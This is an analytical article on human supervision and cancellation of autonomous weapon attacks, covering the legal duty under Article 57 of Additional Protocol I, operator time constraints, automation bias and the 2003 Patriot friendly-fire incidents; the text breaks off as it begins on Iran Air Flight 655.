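# Loss of the ability to cancel, supervise or deactivate an autonomous attack

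## What it means to stop an autonomous attack

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and several states define an autonomous weapon system as a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. Engineers built the first automatic air defence system during the Second World War, according to *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Seconds or hours can pass between activation and the strike, and circumstances can change in that time. A person can respond to those changes only if they can still supervise, cancel or deactivate the attack.

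Once activated, the weapon no longer needs a person to select and strike targets. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a legal paper first published in October 2025, describes how sensor readings of heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound or electromagnetic signals then trigger the force. The weapon uses software or a mechanism to compare these readings with a target profile, a generalised pattern such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, and strikes when they match. The user, meaning anyone who plans, decides on or carries out the attack, therefore knows what kind of thing will set off a strike, but not which one, or exactly where and when.

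### From activation to impact

The two verbs in the definition, select and apply force, cover a longer sequence of steps. In the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), a report on the technical side of human control, selecting includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking an object. The sequence is easiest to see in a loitering munition, an expendable drone with a built-in warhead. After launch it flies to the target area, circles while searching, acquires a target and dives at it, tracking it until impact. Activation can come later than launch, since the munition may travel to the area before anyone enables it to strike.

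*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report of SIPRI and the ICRC (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), lists the powers of a person supervising an autonomous weapon: to authorise, veto or override its targeting functions, to abort a task, and to deactivate the system. Supervision, often called having a human "on the loop", means watching the weapon and its surroundings with the power to step in, and it can last the whole flight.

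The ways a person can intervene differ in how much they stop. An override blocks one strike but leaves the weapon active, so it is useful only after the weapon has selected a target. Suspending an attack halts it temporarily, while cancelling it ends it permanently. Both terms come from the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires attackers to call off an attack in some circumstances. A person can do either during the search, before any target has appeared. Deactivation switches off the weapon's ability to select and strike targets, so it prevents all further strikes by a gun that can fire many times.

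The point at which an operator can no longer cancel, supervise or deactivate an attack depends on the weapon. With a gun, it comes when the round is fired. A loitering munition is itself the projectile, so an operator with a working link may be able to break off the attack even after the dive has begun.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins, which affects what can be cancelled. On one reading, the attack starts only when the weapon detects or selects a target, which leaves little more than the final moments to cancel it. The ICRC and Boulanin and colleagues both say it starts at activation. Boulanin and colleagues argue that from then on, anything in the area that fits the target profile is in danger, even if no sensor has detected it yet. This reading is more useful here because it makes the whole search part of an attack that someone might need to stop.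 The ICRC adds that each strike is a separate attack that begins at activation, so one activation can start several attacks. An override ends one of them, while deactivation ends all that remain.

A person needs more than an off switch to stop an autonomous attack. The ICRC names three conditions for effective intervention: continuous awareness of the situation, enough time, and a mechanism for intervening, which means a permanent communication link for a remote system or physical controls for one close at hand. Even when all three are met, the weapon takes time to respond to a person's decision. Boulanin and colleagues put this delay at anything from milliseconds to minutes. A command that takes a minute to arrive is fast enough during a long search for a target, but too late if the weapon is already diving.

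### A two-hour hunt for troop carriers

In a hypothetical case, a commander sends a loitering munition to spend two hours searching a fixed area for enemy troop carriers to attack. The latest information shows no civilian traffic there. The target profile combines the shape and heat pattern of a troop carrier. After forty minutes, the munition has found no targets, and civilians fleeing in similar vehicles enter the area.

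The munition is unchanged, and its target profile still matches exactly what it matched at the start. But the commander's assumption about what would drive through the area is now false, and the munition has eighty minutes of searching left.

An operator who sees the column on a video link can let the search continue and override any dive at a civilian vehicle, but each vehicle that fits the profile needs a separate veto, perhaps within seconds. Suspending the attack until the column has passed is safer, provided that someone can tell when the last car has gone. Cancelling the attack ends the search. An operator who never learns of the column has the same controls but no reason to use them. If there is no link, the attack continues for the remaining eighty minutes on the basis of what the commander knew at activation.

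The case is plausible. The ICRC warns of a high risk of much the same mistake, in which a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over hits similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

Stopping an attack can itself be dangerous. The ICRC notes that an immediate interruption is sometimes worse than a later one, because an aircraft cannot simply halt in mid-air. After someone cancels a munition's attack, it is still in flight and still carries its explosive. Some of the larger models can return to base, but SIPRI found that most models could not be recovered and destroyed themselves if they found no target.

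### How much the person decides

Supervision is one of several ways to divide the work between person and weapon. Boulanin and colleagues, adapting a classification by Daniele Amoroso and others, distinguish four types of human deliberation about a target. The last column of the table below adds what each arrangement implies when no instruction reaches the weapon.

| Type | What the weapon does | What the person does | If no instruction comes |
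|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strikes on command | Deliberates about the target before every use of force | No strike |
| 2 | Offers a list of targets | Chooses which to strike | No strike |
| 3 | Selects a target | Must approve the strike | No strike |
| 4 | Selects a target and strikes it | May override, veto or cancel | The strike goes ahead |

A weapon is remote-controlled, not autonomous, if its user deliberates about each specific target. This includes weapons that propose a list of targets or wait for approval. If the user approves the machine's calculation without deliberating, Boulanin and colleagues write, such weapons could be autonomous ones "masquerading as remote-controlled systems".

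Losing contact matters much more for some weapons than for others, as the column on silence shows. A broken link ends the attack if the weapon needs approval for each strike, but if a person holds only a veto, the attack continues and the veto is lost. The munition over the troop carriers' road is subject only to a veto while its link works. Once the link fails, nobody can stop it, and the table has no row for such a weapon.

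### Supervision in weapons already in use

Close-in defence guns come closest to the ideal of a supervised weapon. The Phalanx, which protects warships at short range, fires at an object if the object is getting closer, its predicted path ends at the defended point, and its speed is within a set range. A commander activates the gun and can stop it at any time, and an operator watching it can abort an engagement. SIPRI assumes that such guns normally run under this kind of supervision, but information on the rules for their use is scarce. Operators also have little time to abort. Rapier, a British air defence system, took six seconds from detecting a target to launching a missile.

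Active protection systems shoot down anti-tank missiles and rockets just before they hit an armoured vehicle. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can intercept a typical missile only if it is launched from at least 400 metres away, while one that reacts in half a millisecond can intercept a missile launched from ten metres. No crew can approve or veto a shot at that pace, and all 17 models that SIPRI identified were built to run the whole sequence on their own. The crew can still deactivate the system, for example when their own infantry are standing next to the vehicle. Losing the veto in practice is tolerable as long as the crew can recognise such dangers and deactivate the system before a missile arrives.

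The level of supervision may also depend on a weapon's settings. The South Korean firm DODAAM designed its Super aEgis II sentry gun to detect, warn and shoot people without an operator. Prospective customers worried about mistakes, so the firm added a mode in which an operator must enter a password and give the order to fire, and another in which an operator supervises the gun and can override it. The unsupervised mode remained available. According to DODAAM, every customer at the time of SIPRI's survey used the password mode.

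Loitering munitions vary most in whether an operator can stop an attack. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 of them and found that manufacturers advertise most existing models as weapons under human control. In this mode, the operator would authorise each strike, watch through a two-way data link, and be able to call off the attack if conditions change. Used that way, they are not clearly autonomous weapons. The standard exception is the Israeli Harpy, which searches for radar installations by their emissions and can attack them without human involvement after launch, although Bode and Watts note that it remains unclear whether anyone has fielded it in that mode. In 2017, SIPRI counted only four operational models that could find, track and attack targets alone. One of the family, the Harpy NG, can stay in the air for nine hours, long enough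 for conditions on the ground to change.

A military can use a weapon without the data link its manufacturer advertises. A soldier normally controls the Kargu, a small Turkish drone that carries an explosive charge. According to PAX's *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, UN experts reported that Kargu drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without any contact with the soldier.

Nobody supervises a mine after it is laid. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, since a person lays them and a sensor reading, such as weight or contact, triggers them. The armed forces that laid them tried to make up for this lack of supervision with fences and warning signs. These failed to protect civilians, and in 1997 states agreed on a treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

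Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that humans directly supervise all existing autonomous weapons. That is too strong, because on the same page they call the supervision of landmines impossible and claim only that "most" loitering munitions are meant to operate under supervision. The ICRC wrote "almost all" in 2019 and again in the version of its legal paper current in 2026, so the difference in wording is not evidence that supervision has declined since 2020. "Almost all" is best read as a claim about types of weapon, since it would probably be false if every individual mine were counted.

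### Three neighbouring problems

Losing the ability to stop an attack is different from not choosing its specific target, though the two are easy to confuse. The user of an autonomous weapon never chooses the specific target, even with the best supervision. The officer who activates a Phalanx does not know which missile it will hit but can turn it off. In the invented case, the commander did not choose a particular vehicle either, but this did no harm until the civilians arrived and there was no way to recall the munition.

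Malfunction is also a separate problem from losing the ability to stop an attack. The ICRC distinguishes reliability, which concerns how often a system fails, from predictability, which concerns what it will do and cause in given circumstances. A mine that always explodes under a certain weight is perfectly reliable, but nobody can predict who will step on it. A munition that dives at a fleeing family because their car fits the target profile has also worked as designed. The two problems overlap when the off switch or the radio breaks.

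Many ordinary missiles cannot be recalled either. Operators can redirect some in flight, but "fire-and-forget" missiles accept no new instructions after launch. With an ordinary guided missile, though, the user picks the target before launch, and the missile uses its autonomy only to reach it. If civilians approach the target after launch, nobody can divert a fire-and-forget missile, but it will not search for another vehicle. The British Dual-Mode Brimstone is a borderline case because its operator can assign it an area to search for armoured vehicles instead of a specific target. SIPRI describes it as working like a fire-and-forget missile, fully autonomous after launch, with optional laser guidance for operators who want control. Without the laser, it searches for targets as the munition in the example does, and no one can call it off.

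A jammed signal, an inattentive operator or a strike too fast to interrupt is enough to prevent people from stopping an autonomous attack, even if the machine does not resist being switched off.

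## Does the law require that an attack can be called off?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I lists the precautions that attackers must take to spare civilians. Under paragraph 2(b), an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates.

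Customary law, which binds states because they follow it as law and not because they signed it, has a very similar rule. Rule 19 in the ICRC's 2005 study of customary law requires each party to a conflict to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack. The treaty provision lacks that qualifier and does not say who must act, but it lists special protection as a separate ground, which Rule 19 does not. Lawyers do not read the treaty literally, which would require recalling a shell in mid-air, and the ICRC cites both provisions together for a duty to do everything feasible.

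"Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the humanitarian and military circumstances of the time. The ICRC's *Precautions in attack*, an entry in its online casebook, lists factors that can affect what is feasible: the urgency of destroying the target, the accuracy of the available weapons, how close civilians are, the safety of the attacker's own forces, and the alternatives. The Protocol does not define "becomes apparent". At a minimum, an attacker must act on the information reasonably available from all sources.

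The United States and Türkiye have not joined the Protocol, so the customary rule matters most for them. In 2021 SIPRI noted that the rules on conducting attacks generally count as customary law, which binds every party to a conflict. American scholars who defend autonomous weapons have also treated Article 57 as customary. Schmitt and Thurnher, two lawyers at the US Naval War College, did so in *Out of the Loop* (2013), and the law professor Jensen did so for the article's second paragraph in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020).

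Neither provision mentions a radio link or an off switch. The argument that the law nonetheless requires attacks to be stoppable goes like this:

1. An attacker must call off an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.
2. This duty falls on people, not on machines.
3. People can fulfil it only if they can learn of the change and act on it in time.
4. Some autonomous weapons make that impossible.
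5. Using such a weapon is therefore unlawful, or lawful only under other limits that protect civilians as well.

Nobody disputes the duty to call off an unlawful attack. In 2019 the Group of Governmental Experts, which discusses autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, agreed that the law imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not machines". With some weapons, such as mines and munitions without a data link, people can't intervene after deployment. The dispute is over whether people must themselves be able to notice that an attack is unlawful and stop it, and over what follows if they can't.

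### If nobody notices

The duty to call off an attack applies only when the reason for doing so becomes apparent, so it does not arise for a commander who never hears about the fleeing civilians. On this reading, attackers must use any means they have of stopping the attack, but the law does not require them to have one. The phrase "everything feasible" seems to support this reading, because a commander with no link to the weapon has no feasible way to stop it.

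The problem with this reading is that an army could reduce its duties by buying weapons that send back no information. The ICRC answers that attackers must do everything feasible to obtain information, and must keep collecting and analysing it during the attack as far as they can. Bruun, Bo and Goussac, who surveyed the positions of states and experts in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (2023), cite the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol. There the ICRC concludes that "even greater caution is required" when attackers have no direct view of the objective because of distance or darkness.

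Some states go further, according to Bruun and colleagues, and infer from the duty to cancel that a person must be involved, and exercise judgement, in real time while the weapon applies force. The duty is conditional, so it is weak support for that requirement. Attackers must keep checking whether to cancel only as far as is feasible, and they can do very little checking once a munition without a communications link is in the air. If the law forbids attackers to put themselves in that position, the prohibition has to apply earlier, when they choose the weapon.

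### Choosing a weapon that someone can stop

Article 57 requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot excuse a failure to take precautions that would have been feasible with a different weapon. If one weapon strikes too fast for anyone to intervene, and another available weapon would let a person step in and so reduce the harm to civilians, the rules may require the attacker to use the second. They may also require an attacker choosing between two autonomous weapons to use the one that a person can quickly deactivate.

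Schmitt and Thurnher oppose a ban on autonomous weapons, but they reach a rule similar to the ICRC's and call it the key to the whole controversy. In their view, the law forbids an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one is likely to do less collateral damage, is no less likely to succeed, and poses no significant risk to its operator. Because the ICRC and two of its opponents in the wider debate nearly agree on this rule, it is the firmest legal ground for requiring that an attack can be stopped.

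This ground is also limited, because the rule compares weapons and sets no minimum standard. If the alternative is a piloted aircraft that the enemy would probably shoot down, or a remote-controlled drone in an area full of jammers, the commander may be free to use a weapon that nobody can stop. The ability to stop the weapon also counts only as far as it reduces the expected harm, and over open sea with no civilian shipping it might protect no one.

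Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that an autonomous weapon could carry better sensors than the available crewed systems, or non-lethal arms that those systems lack. In that case, a commander who had both kinds of system would have a legal reason to choose the autonomous weapon.

### Missiles that nobody can recall

Armed forces have always used weapons that they cannot call back. Jensen quotes the defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who trace such weapons back to the catapult and even to the first rock thrown as a weapon. They write that the essence of a projectile weapon is "the inability to suspend and abort the attack after launch". Jensen accepts that some attacks cannot be cancelled after launch, and argues that the continuing duty to check and cancel applies before launch.

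This defeats any claim that every lawful weapon must be recallable. It is less clear whether it also covers a munition that hunts for two hours, because the commander can examine less before launch. Staff can find out what stands next to a cruise missile's chosen target, even if the missile flies a long way, and Schmitt and Thurnher mention an American one, the AGM-129A, with a range of up to 2,000 miles. They can't find out what stands next to whatever will match a loitering munition's profile, and the longer the search lasts, the greater the chance that this will be something nobody considered.

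Schmitt and Thurnher similarly conclude that the more time has passed since a person last programmed the weapon, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes. Their example is a weapon programmed with a "pattern of life" analysis of the target area, which may be out of date by the time of the strike. A standard of reasonableness therefore puts some limit on how long a weapon can search unsupervised, but it doesn't specify a length of time.

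Jensen also writes that all autonomous weapon systems must be able to cancel or suspend an attack on the basis of evidence from outside or from the system itself. This is hard to reconcile with the comparison to missiles. He calls it a legal requirement, partly a matter of design, which states should test when they review new weapons. He denies that the law requires human judgement in targeting, but still insists that the ability to cancel must always exist, though not that a person must have it.

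### Could the machine do the cancelling?

Bruun and colleagues found broad agreement among states that existing law does not prevent people from relying on autonomous functions, within limits, to carry out parts of their legal obligations.

Schmitt and Thurnher describe how a weapon might cancel its own attack. Before launch, a person sets limits in the software, called "shut-down criteria", such as the greatest civilian harm acceptable for a given type of target. In their example, the limit for an enemy tank in a high-intensity war might be one civilian death. If the sensors indicate that a strike would exceed the limit, the weapon breaks off the attack or signals an operator for guidance. On this account, people still make every legal judgement, but they make it earlier, when they program the weapon, launch it, or adjust it by radio during the mission.

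Germany has made a similar argument in the Group of Governmental Experts. Bruun and colleagues report its view that a person does not necessarily have to deactivate a weapon, and that the weapon may lawfully deactivate itself if necessary. Germany also considers human intervention unnecessary where users have "sufficient assurance" that the weapon will act foreseeably and in line with the law and their intentions.

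The ICRC argues that instructions given before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel continues after the instructions are given. It also argues that a self-deactivation mechanism or a sensor-based fuse does not by itself satisfy the requirement to take all feasible precautions.

The argument from a continuing duty is not quite conclusive, because a machine that checks its criteria every second is also acting continuously. A stronger objection to relying on these checks is that the criteria cover only what the programmers anticipated and the sensors can detect. In the troop-carrier example, a limit on the number of people visible near the target would miss a family sitting inside a vehicle. Other changes, such as a local truce, would not be visible on the road. After a truce, destroying the carriers may no longer offer any military advantage, and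 Boulanin and colleagues point out that attacking an object is then impermissible. News of the truce would reach a headquarters, but the munition could not respond to it unless someone could pass it on.

Better technology could meet part of this objection. In 2013, Schmitt and Thurnher thought machines would be unlikely to make the law's subjective evaluations for the foreseeable future, so their case rests on human judgements stored in advance rather than on machine judgement. But Boulanin and colleagues describe a disagreement that better technology would not settle. Some experts see the need for human control as a response to current technical limits and expect it to shrink as weapons improve. Others hold that the law requires people to make these judgements, so even an excellent machine could not take over.

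### When the attack begins

Article 57(2)(b) applies to an "attack", which the Protocol defines as an act of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. There is nothing to cancel until an attack has begun. In the view of Boulanin and colleagues, an attack begins when the weapon is activated, and they support this with an analogy to mines. In a 1982 survey by an international society of military lawyers, the general feeling was that an attack exists whenever a laid mine directly endangers a person, even if nobody has stepped on it.

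In a 2019 paper, the United States argued that "the mere activation of a weapon system might not constitute an 'attack' at all", and that a single firing might be only one part of an attack. By contrast, some of the 27 legal experts at a SIPRI workshop in Stockholm in November 2022 argued that every shot is an attack. How an attack is defined matters because, as Bruun and colleagues note, each new attack calls for a new legal assessment and new precautions.

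In the troop-carrier example, if the attack began when the munition was activated, it is already under way when the civilians arrive at minute forty. A commander who learns of the column and can expect the munition to strike it must then do everything feasible to suspend or cancel the search, even though the munition has not yet found a target.

If the attack begins only when the munition selects a vehicle, there is no attack to cancel at minute forty. The commander must still take constant care to spare civilians, because that duty covers military operations in general. But the duty to cancel arises only at selection and may last a few seconds. That would leave an operator more room to rely on last-second vetoes, which is riskier.

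The later starting point is still strict in some respects. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify the target and weigh the expected harm before they attack. If the attack starts at selection, those checks should rest on the facts at selection, when the civilians are already on the road. Without a link, nobody can make those checks then. Anyone who defends the weapon on this reading has to argue either that the commander's judgement at launch was good enough or that the machine can do the checking. The activation reading is preferable partly because it directly tests the commander's decision, including its consequences over the next two hours.

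Suppose now that the munition has no link and a scout radios headquarters about the column. The danger is apparent and, on the activation reading, the attack is under way, but the commander cannot stop it. Failing to do so is therefore not a breach, and legality depends on the decision to launch. The ICRC discusses almost the same case and concludes that activating a weapon against troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. Users must take account of all reasonably foreseeable changes throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active.

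The commander would therefore have broken the law if nearby fighting made it likely that civilians would flee along that road within two hours. The commander would also have broken the law if a munition with a working link was available, would have served the military purpose equally well, and would have reduced the expected harm. If neither was true, the deaths on the road might involve no violation. Bruun and colleagues found that states and experts seem to agree that unintended harm from an honest error is not unlawful if the attacker took enough care, but they have not settled how much is enough.

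### What states accept

The law contains no general rule that every attack must remain stoppable until impact. It does require attackers to use the means of stopping that they have, and when a better choice is feasible, it can forbid using a weapon that nobody can stop. Boulanin and colleagues go somewhat further and consider human supervision necessary in all but the most static and predictable environments. The ICRC holds that designers need to give users the ability to monitor and deactivate these weapons, but even it allows for some that lack this ability if they have effective self-destruction or self-neutralization and a backup that deactivates them.

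Experts also disagree about how far the duty applies to weapon design. At the Stockholm workshop, some argued that states developing autonomous weapons must preserve the user's ability to cancel an attack, because otherwise the duty would have no practical effect. Others regarded fail-safes as characteristics that a commander considers when choosing a weapon. On that view, a weapon that allows no intervention may still be lawful in limited circumstances.

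In March 2023 Australia, Canada, Japan, the Republic of Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted their *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* to the Group of Governmental Experts. The draft would have commanders and planners assess which precautions are feasible, and these "may" include monitoring the weapon's operation. Developers should consider measures such as self-deactivation. Combatants may rely on autonomous functions in good faith and with due diligence, depending on how well the function should perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. None of the seven articles mentions cancelling or suspending an attack. The omission does not remove the duty to do so, since the final article disclaims any intention to create legal obligations or authorise departures from them. But it does show that six militarily significant states did not include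 a standing ability to stop the weapon in their account of what they think existing law requires.

Türkiye took a similar position in September 2026, as the Group was finishing its report. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, its delegate said that references to control and human judgement in the text set no new legal standards and should not be read as requiring "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. By itself, this leaves open whether the law requires that an attack can be called off, because a commander can keep the ability to stop a munition without steering it all the way.

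The delegate's other, more fundamental reservation was that Türkiye accepted the word "must" in several paragraphs only as a reflection of obligations each state already has. Türkiye declined to acknowledge that those paragraphs express settled customary law. The statement did not single out the duty to cancel. But custom is the main source of that duty for a state outside the Protocol, and a state that disputes the custom can also dispute what the custom requires of a weapon's design.

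## How the ability to intervene is lost

Whatever the law requires, a person can stop an attack only while the ICRC's three conditions hold: the person is aware of the situation, has time to act, and has a working control or communication link.

### A time budget

Understanding the situation and deciding what to do both take time, so time spent on one leaves less for the other. In a hypothetical case, a loitering munition takes 20 seconds from selecting a target to impact. Its video takes 2 seconds to reach the operator, who needs 8 seconds to understand the situation and 5 to decide, and the command takes 2 seconds to travel back. That adds up to 17 seconds, so the operator can stop the strike with 3 seconds to spare.

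If two munitions select targets at the same moment and the operator deals with them in turn, the second has to wait.

| Seconds after selection (invented) | First munition | Second munition |
|---|---|---|
| Video reaches the operator | 2 | 2 |
| Operator turns to it | 2 | 15 |
| Operator grasps the situation | 10 | 23 |
| Operator decides | 15 | 28 |
| Command reaches the munition | 17 | 30 |
| Impact | 20 | 20 |

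The second command arrives ten seconds too late. With these timings, stopping *n* simultaneous strikes one by one takes 4 + 13*n* seconds. The operator could stop both strikes in time only if the second munition selected its target more than ten seconds after the first, or if one command deactivated both. A joint command could arrive at 17 seconds, but it would also call off a strike that the operator had not yet examined and that might have been lawful.

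The margin is thin even with one munition. Two more seconds of signal delay each way would eliminate it, as would an operator needing 12 seconds instead of 8 to understand the picture. Some real weapons are faster than this. Rapier takes six seconds from detection to launch, which is less time than the hypothetical operator needs to understand the picture. The ICRC notes that air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could deactivate them.

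Operators supervise robots in outer space and deep under the sea because long signal delays rule out steering them directly. The ICRC points out that this kind of supervision requires the operator to predict how the machine and its surroundings will behave by the time a command arrives. That is much harder on a road near the fighting than on the seabed.

### One operator, many weapons

Adding people is the obvious remedy for the second munition. Boulanin and colleagues report a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, who studied how many people it takes to run robots safely:

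N<sub>h</sub> = N<sub>v</sub> + N<sub>p</sub> + 1

Here N<sub>h</sub> is the number of people, N<sub>v</sub> the number of vehicles and N<sub>p</sub> the number of payloads they carry, and the last person is a safety officer. Two munitions with one payload each would need 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 people. Two of them could handle the strikes in parallel, and both commands would arrive at 17 seconds.

The formula is a rule of thumb with no term for speed, so it gives the same result whether a munition strikes in 20 seconds or two. Murphy and Burke also found that having too many people makes coordination inefficient and exposes more operators to danger.

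Swarms would need more people than an army is likely to assign to them. In 2019 the ICRC described a shift towards swarms of several hundred robots. By the formula, 300 munitions with one payload each would need 601 people. On the invented time budget, a single operator would need 3,904 seconds, or about 65 minutes, to veto 300 simultaneous strikes one after another. In practice a supervisor would have to watch the swarm as a whole and suspend or deactivate all of it, giving up the ability to override individual strikes.

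A machine could instead pass only the doubtful cases to a person. In *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025) worked out which cases to refer when a person's accuracy falls as the workload rises. For each contact, their method compares the expected loss if the machine decides with the expected loss if the person does, then refers the contacts for which referral reduces the expected loss most.

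In one of their illustrations, the penalty is 8 for a false alarm, 12 for a miss and 0.5 for each referral to a person. If the machine estimates a 50 per cent chance that a contact is hostile, its better choice without referral is to call the contact hostile, with an expected penalty of 0.5 × 8 = 4. If a lightly loaded person errs 10 per cent of the time on either kind of contact (an invented rate), referral lowers the expected penalty to 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.5. If overload raises the error rate to 40 per cent, referral raises the expected penalty to 0.5 + 1.6 + 2.4 = 4.5, which is worse than letting the machine decide.

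Kaza and colleagues also tested the method with people at a simulated radar screen, who classified 8 to 13 contacts in two minutes. The participants made mistakes under time pressure even though they had a rule to follow. Deciding separately whether to refer each contact to the operator worked significantly better than a policy that ignored what the machine had observed about each one. The result supports rationing an operator's attention carefully, but it doesn't show that the operator would catch the machine's confident mistakes, because the method tends not to refer them.

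### Watching without taking part

The 8 seconds in the time budget are based on an alert operator. Boulanin and colleagues write that people are by default bad supervisors of autonomous systems, because their attention is neither constant nor consistent. They describe several ways attention fails.

Over-trust, or automation bias, is the habit of assuming the system is right. Operators watch a system less closely the more reliable they believe it to be, particularly if they have several systems to watch, so good performance can make supervision worse. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

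Under-trust is the opposite problem, in which operators ignore correct information or override the system without good reason, often because it has a record of false alarms or a confusing display. It leads an operator with a veto to stop a correct strike, whereas over-trust leads them to let a wrong one go ahead.

The out-of-the-loop problem affects even operators whose trust is well judged. Someone who has only been watching can't work out what is happening quickly enough to take over in an emergency. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of work with air defence systems as an engineering psychologist, most recently at the US Army Research Laboratory. He writes that such operators notice abnormal situations later, take longer to respond, and over the years lose the skills they would need. Simulators are of limited help because the extreme situations in which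 a person must step in are the hardest to train for.

Long missions make these problems worse. Hawley calls it unrealistic to expect high vigilance from someone who monitors a system for long periods in which nothing unusual happens. Supervising a two-hour search over an empty road is this kind of task.

Opaque software adds to the delay. When the system does something unexpected, the operator has to work out what it is doing before deciding whether to stop it. Operators need to understand a weapon well enough to predict what it will do, and Boulanin and colleagues warn that machine learning makes this harder. The ICRC adds that image-recognition software makes mistakes no human would make, so an operator's sense of which scenes are difficult is a poor guide to when to watch closely.

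Operators can also shift responsibility for the outcome to the machine, which the ICRC calls the moral buffer. An operator who regards the strike as the machine's decision has less reason to use the few seconds available to question it.

Training may reduce over-trust in algorithms. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point a target identification task, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft. The cadets identified the aircraft, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who were similar in age and education. The cadets trusted the algorithm's advice more appropriately than the public did. The researchers cautiously link this difference to military education and exposure to AI.

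That is encouraging, but the survey was quite different from supervising a weapon. The cadets were volunteers from an introductory course. They took a median of 12 minutes and had to choose an answer themselves, whereas an operator with a veto may have watched for hours, and the weapon strikes if the operator does nothing.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is an American air and missile defence system. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. The operator can abort the missile in flight in either mode. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members.

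On the night of 22 March, a Patriot battery in Kuwait tracked the returning Tornado as it began its descent. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, the radar display showed the Tornado as an anti-radar missile coming straight at the battery. The aircraft did not answer the automatic "friend or foe" query, probably because its equipment had lost power without warning the crew. The battery had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If it had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

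The inquiry listed many other contributory factors. The criteria for recognising a hostile missile were too broad for the known Iraqi threat. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft. US Central Command found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

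After this, Hawley recounts, commanders told units to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which was meant to allow a second look. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. The battalion's batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. With no ballistic missile there, the interceptor's seeker found the F-18 instead.

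An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, who had not terminated the engagement after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias because he believes the crew never knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft. An abort command was available, but the crew had no reason to use it because they thought they were shooting at a missile. The standby arrangement was another chance to intervene, but it failed because the officer either did not know or did not remember which mode the batteries were in.

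The official findings only partly support Boulanin and colleagues' view that the out-of-the-loop problem caused both shootings. Inattention does not explain the Tornado's faulty transponder or the missing radio equipment, and the British inquiry describes a crew that acted as its training and rules directed. It is also unclear how much that crew was only supervising, because the British summary describes a decision to launch, while Hawley's account implies that the unit was in automatic mode. Boulanin and colleagues also cite a much-quoted question about how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", which they attribute to the commander in charge of the Patriots at the time. Hawley attributes it to Major General Michael Vane and dates it to 2004. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone* identifies Vane as the Army's chief of air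 defence artillery, who was worried about "unwarranted trust in automation".

Some of the causes were decades old. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few other objects it could hit. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is more air traffic. Hawley's main criticism of the design is that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement. The Army at first told units not to use the mode, then came to rely on it after the 1991 Gulf War, while reducing crews' experience and training. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' skills in tracking other air traffic.

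The Army later added oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short, and that similar incidents still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script. He considered an automated system with an inadequately trained crew to be in effect fully automated.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The official inquiry's account of the incident differs from that of Boulanin and colleagues, who call it a famous example of under-trust in an autonomous air defence system.

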